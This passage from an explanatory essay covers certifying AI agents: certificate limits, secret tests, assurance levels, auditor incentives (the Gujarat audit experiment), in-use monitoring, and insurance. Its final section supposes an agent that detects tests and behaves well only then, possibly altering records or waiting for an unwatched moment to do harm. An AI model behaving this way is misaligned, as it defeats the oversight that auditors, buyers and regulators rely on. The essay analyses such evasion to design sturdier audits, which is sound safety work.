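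One group of AI safety researchers has proposed turning accepted arguments into fixed rules, which would make assessors more consistent. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases have to stay flexible. If assessors only checked that a case contained the approved steps, certification would again be defined by passing a procedure, this time a check of documents.

A safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers wanted to believe, a failure safety engineers call "paper safety". Industries have found safety cases workable over sixty years of use, but we can't tell from that record how many accidents the cases prevented, because the same industries also had inspectors and machines that engineers understood well. AI developers can say much less about why a training decision makes a model safe, so they will probably rely more on tests in their safety cases.

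### Put the limits on the certificate

A safety case may run to hundreds of pages, and most buyers will see only the certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. The certificate should also state what kind of change would require a new assessment. Levy and Perl's certificate also includes a failure rate for a stated domain.

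The bank's agent scored 0.96, so its present certificate reads "Approved". Suppose that the test contained 1,000 scenarios, 100 of which included a sanctions match. A certificate with its limits stated could read:

> We tested version 3.1 of this agent, with the bank's own settings, on 1,000 new scenarios in Vietnamese and English. It handled 960 correctly on its first attempt. At 95% confidence, it fails in no more than 5.2% of scenarios of this kind. It missed 12 of the 100 sanctions matches, so it may miss up to 19% of such matches. We generated the scenarios from regulations and give no failure rate for real customers. We have assumed, but not tested, that the agent treats real customers as it treats simulated ones. This certificate lapses after six months, or as soon as anyone changes the agent, its settings or its tools.

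A certificate could describe the same agent and test results with only the word "Approved" or with a longer text. A bank that saw only "Approved" might let the agent screen customers unattended, while a bank that read the longer text would have a person check for sanctions matches.

With the longer wording, readers can see which part of the linking claim the tests support and which part is an assumption, so they are less likely to credit the certifier with a claim it never made. The added words are not further evidence for the linking claim.

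Many buyers want a yes or a no and won't read a paragraph of conditions. The certifier can give them a short verdict that includes the main limit, such as "Approved for sanctions screening with human review". A harder problem is that suppliers will prefer a certifier who prints only "Approved", because a certificate that states the limit looks worse. No certifier can solve that alone. Governments and large customers would have to refuse certificates that lack the required entries, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that public purchasers write auditing requirements into their contracts.

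### Secret questions and a look inside

If a supplier has trained its agent on known test questions, testing it on new ones can show whether it learned more than the answers, as Anthropic's separate audits did for Claude. Keeping the test questions secret therefore supports the assumption that an agent that passes them would do about as well on similar questions.

A certifier can keep its test questions secret and publish everything else, including the target property, the method of gathering cases and the scoring rules, as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam paper. It could also release questions once it has retired them. This would address suppliers' reasonable objection that a secret standard is unfair because they can't prepare for it or check that the examiner is competent. Brundage and colleagues would also let companies correct factual errors before an auditor publishes, without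 letting them influence the conclusions.

Keeping the questions secret is difficult. An auditor usually sends them to a model running on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can record them, so a set of questions stays secret only until its first use. A neutral *secure environment*, which hides the questions from the supplier and the model's inner workings from the auditor, would solve this. Anthropic and AISI have tried one, built by the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems not used in production.

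Auditors can also learn more if they see more than a model's answers. By testing a version without safety filters, they can estimate the worst that could happen if the filters failed. They can repeat some of the company's own tests to see whether it reported only favourable results, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. They can read the company's records of past incidents and interview its staff.

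How much a reader should trust an audit depends on how much of this the auditors could do, so Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). The proposal comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched AVERI in January 2026 because he thinks AI companies shouldn't assess their own work (Fortune, 2026).

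| Level | Typical work | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of questioning several versions of one system, with some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to the system's internals, samples of training records, and staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas, hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
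| AAL-3, high | Years of monitoring, with full access to all models and the right to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon. The case for the upper levels therefore still comes from other industries and from arms control.

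Companies worry that giving assessors deep access will expose their trade secrets. Firms considering a merger already handle this by letting a small team, whose members take no part in related business decisions, study confidential files in a closed room. OpenAI has begun something similar. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. However, OpenAI set up the arrangement itself, and assessors who hope to come back have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

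### Who chooses and pays the tester

An experiment on factory pollution in India shows how much this can matter. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor that the plant chooses and pays. The rules looked strict, because auditors had to renew their licences every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licences for inaccurate reports.

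Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit audits, and randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system for two years. The other plants went on as before. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old system paid an average of 24,000, often less than an honest audit would have cost.
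- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with the repeats earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers made the same unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant. The engineers found 59% above it. Most of the false reports put a plant just inside the limit, where it would attract little attention:

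| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Engineers' checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution at the reformed plants, so the difference didn't come from hiring more honest people. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. In January 2015 the state's regulator adopted random assignment and repeat checks, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

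Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, but they argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat checks. The threat of punishment also mattered. The regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of these plants in the year before the study, so a truthful report could have serious consequences.

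These reforms support the claim that a certified item really passed, but do less to show that passing items behave well. In Gujarat the auditor measured pollution directly, so an honest reading gave the regulator most of the information it wanted. If an AI benchmark is a poor measure of safety, honestly reported scores will still give little information about safety. Even in Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming for the original audit and could have burned less fuel that day, since only the repeat checks were a surprise.

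Assigning auditors at random would also be harder in AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, and an expert on biological weapons can't easily replace one on computer security. A scheme could still draw at random from those qualified for each job, and have a second team repeat part of the work. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and payments from large customers as possible sources of independent funding. They don't yet recommend any of these, because there is little evidence on which works best. Even with independent funding, an auditor can feel pressure to please a developer if it depends on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model. A law that guaranteed access would remove much of that pressure.

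### Watch the system in use, and withdraw the certificate

A certifier can also check the linking claim directly by counting how often certified systems fail in use. Suppose the bank's agent makes 200 decisions a day and its certificate allows a failure rate of 1%. Each week, staff check 60 of its decisions at random, and the certificate is suspended if they find three or more failures. An agent that fails 1% of the time will trigger a suspension by chance about once a year. If an update raises the rate to 5%, staff will find three or more failures in 58% of weeks, and the chance of a suspension within four weeks is 97%.

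By then the agent will have made about 280 mistakes. That may be acceptable if the mistakes are misspelt letters, but not if they are missed terrorists. Random checks are also nearly useless for rare events. If one applicant in 10,000 is on a sanctions list, a weekly sample of 60 will include such a person about once every three years. To check how the agent handles these cases, the bank would have to plant false applicants among the real ones. That is another test, though it is harder for the agent to recognise than a simulation.

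Incident reports can reveal rare failures that a sample misses, if somebody notices and reports them. Brundage and colleagues say that bad publicity after an incident could encourage developers to obscure it, and they want protection for employees who speak up and rewards for those who reveal hidden activity. A missed sanctions match is even less likely to be reported, because the only person certain to know about it is the sanctioned person, who has no wish to complain.

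Different things also need checking at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's management once or twice a year, holding a review after each new release or serious incident, and monitoring the live service automatically and continuously. If a condition on the certificate no longer holds, the certificate should be suspended automatically until someone has reviewed the change. Information security and aviation already have rules of this kind, but the AI industry has not agreed on how large a change in behaviour should trigger a suspension.

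Automatic suspension also reduces the effect of a conflict of interest. A certifier that depends on its clients' fees loses income when it withdraws a certificate, so it will be tempted to wait for more evidence. With a threshold fixed in advance, the certifier doesn't have to decide. Customers may suffer if a service they rely on suddenly loses its certificate, which is a good reason to have a fallback, such as returning to the last approved version or putting a person in charge of each decision.

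### Make the certificate a promise as well

An insurer could back the certificate by agreeing to pay if the certified system causes a loss. Injured customers would then get money even if the linking claim proved false. The insurer would also have a reason to check that claim, and the price of coverage would partly reflect what it found. An insurer that charges $50,000 a year to cover a possible $10 million loss, and expects to make a profit, presumably puts the chance of that loss below 0.5% a year.

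Brundage and colleagues think insurers are well suited to pay auditors, because an insurer that accepts a flattering report will pay for it later in claims. Two of the paper's many co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain business from such a system, but the incentive is real. The Decoder reports the related hope that insurers and large customers could push AI companies to accept audits where no law requires them.

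An insured company may grow careless, because somebody else will pay for its mistakes. Insurers usually respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer and by charging more after a claim. This works for fairly common losses of moderate size, but works badly when one fault affects everyone at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks, each with a 1% chance every year of a $10 million claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will seldom see more than 20. If all the banks use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but an insurer with $5 billion couldn't pay.

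Some losses are too large for any insurer. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI calls a risk systemic if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage would cause an average of $1 billion of harm a year. But an insurer with $5 billion can't lose more than it has, so its average loss is at most $5 million a year, and it has little reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster. A government could promise to pay the rest, but the insurer would still have no reason to care about that part of the loss, and the promise would be worthless if the system killed everyone.

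Insurance also covers only harms that someone can prove and claim for. An applicant whom the bank's agent wrongly rejects may never learn why. The insurer's financial stake therefore adds no evidence that the agent treats such applicants fairly.

### If the system can recognise every test

Suppose an agent always detects when someone is testing it and behaves well only then. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) use the term "Volkswagen problem" for the difficulty of making safety evaluations deception-proof.

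Secret questions would not help against such an agent, since it would recognise them as questions. An honest auditor paid from a central fund would still report a perfect score. The failure rate on the certificate would be wrong for real customers, though the stated assumption that the agent treats them like simulated ones would at least direct a careful reader to the problem. The higher assurance levels mainly protect against a company that deceives its auditors. But a company can give full access in good faith and be as mistaken about its model as the auditors are, and Brundage and colleagues accept that even at AAL-3 the auditors might miss unknown weaknesses in the best alignment methods. Access to the model's internals would help to the extent that researchers can interpret them.

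Monitoring in use would still help if reviewers chose which decisions to check after the agent had made them. When the bank's staff pick 60 past decisions at random, the agent can't tell while making a decision whether someone will review it. Gujarat's auditors likewise didn't know which of their readings the engineers would repeat. An agent that wanted to avoid detection would have to behave well nearly all the time. It could still misbehave where it could alter the records, or wait for a single occasion when it could do the harm before anyone looked. Insurance would still cover ordinary losses, but the insurer would have to set its prices from past claims instead of test results.

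A safety case would keep any part of its argument that didn't depend on the agent's behaviour in tests. The bank could no longer rely on the agent's miss rate of 1 in 100, and at worst the agent might miss every match. But the overnight program is ordinary software that handles a planted name exactly as it handles a real one, so the bank could still claim to miss no more than about 1 match in 10. That is a hundred times worse than the original claim, and the bank would want a better program. It could also prevent the agent from opening accounts, or ask for a formal proof that the agent's software can't reach certain systems.

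Limits of this kind matter most for an action that would do enormous harm the first time it happened. Monitoring would detect it too late and no insurer could cover the damage, so the certifier would need good evidence, before release, that the system could not take that action.
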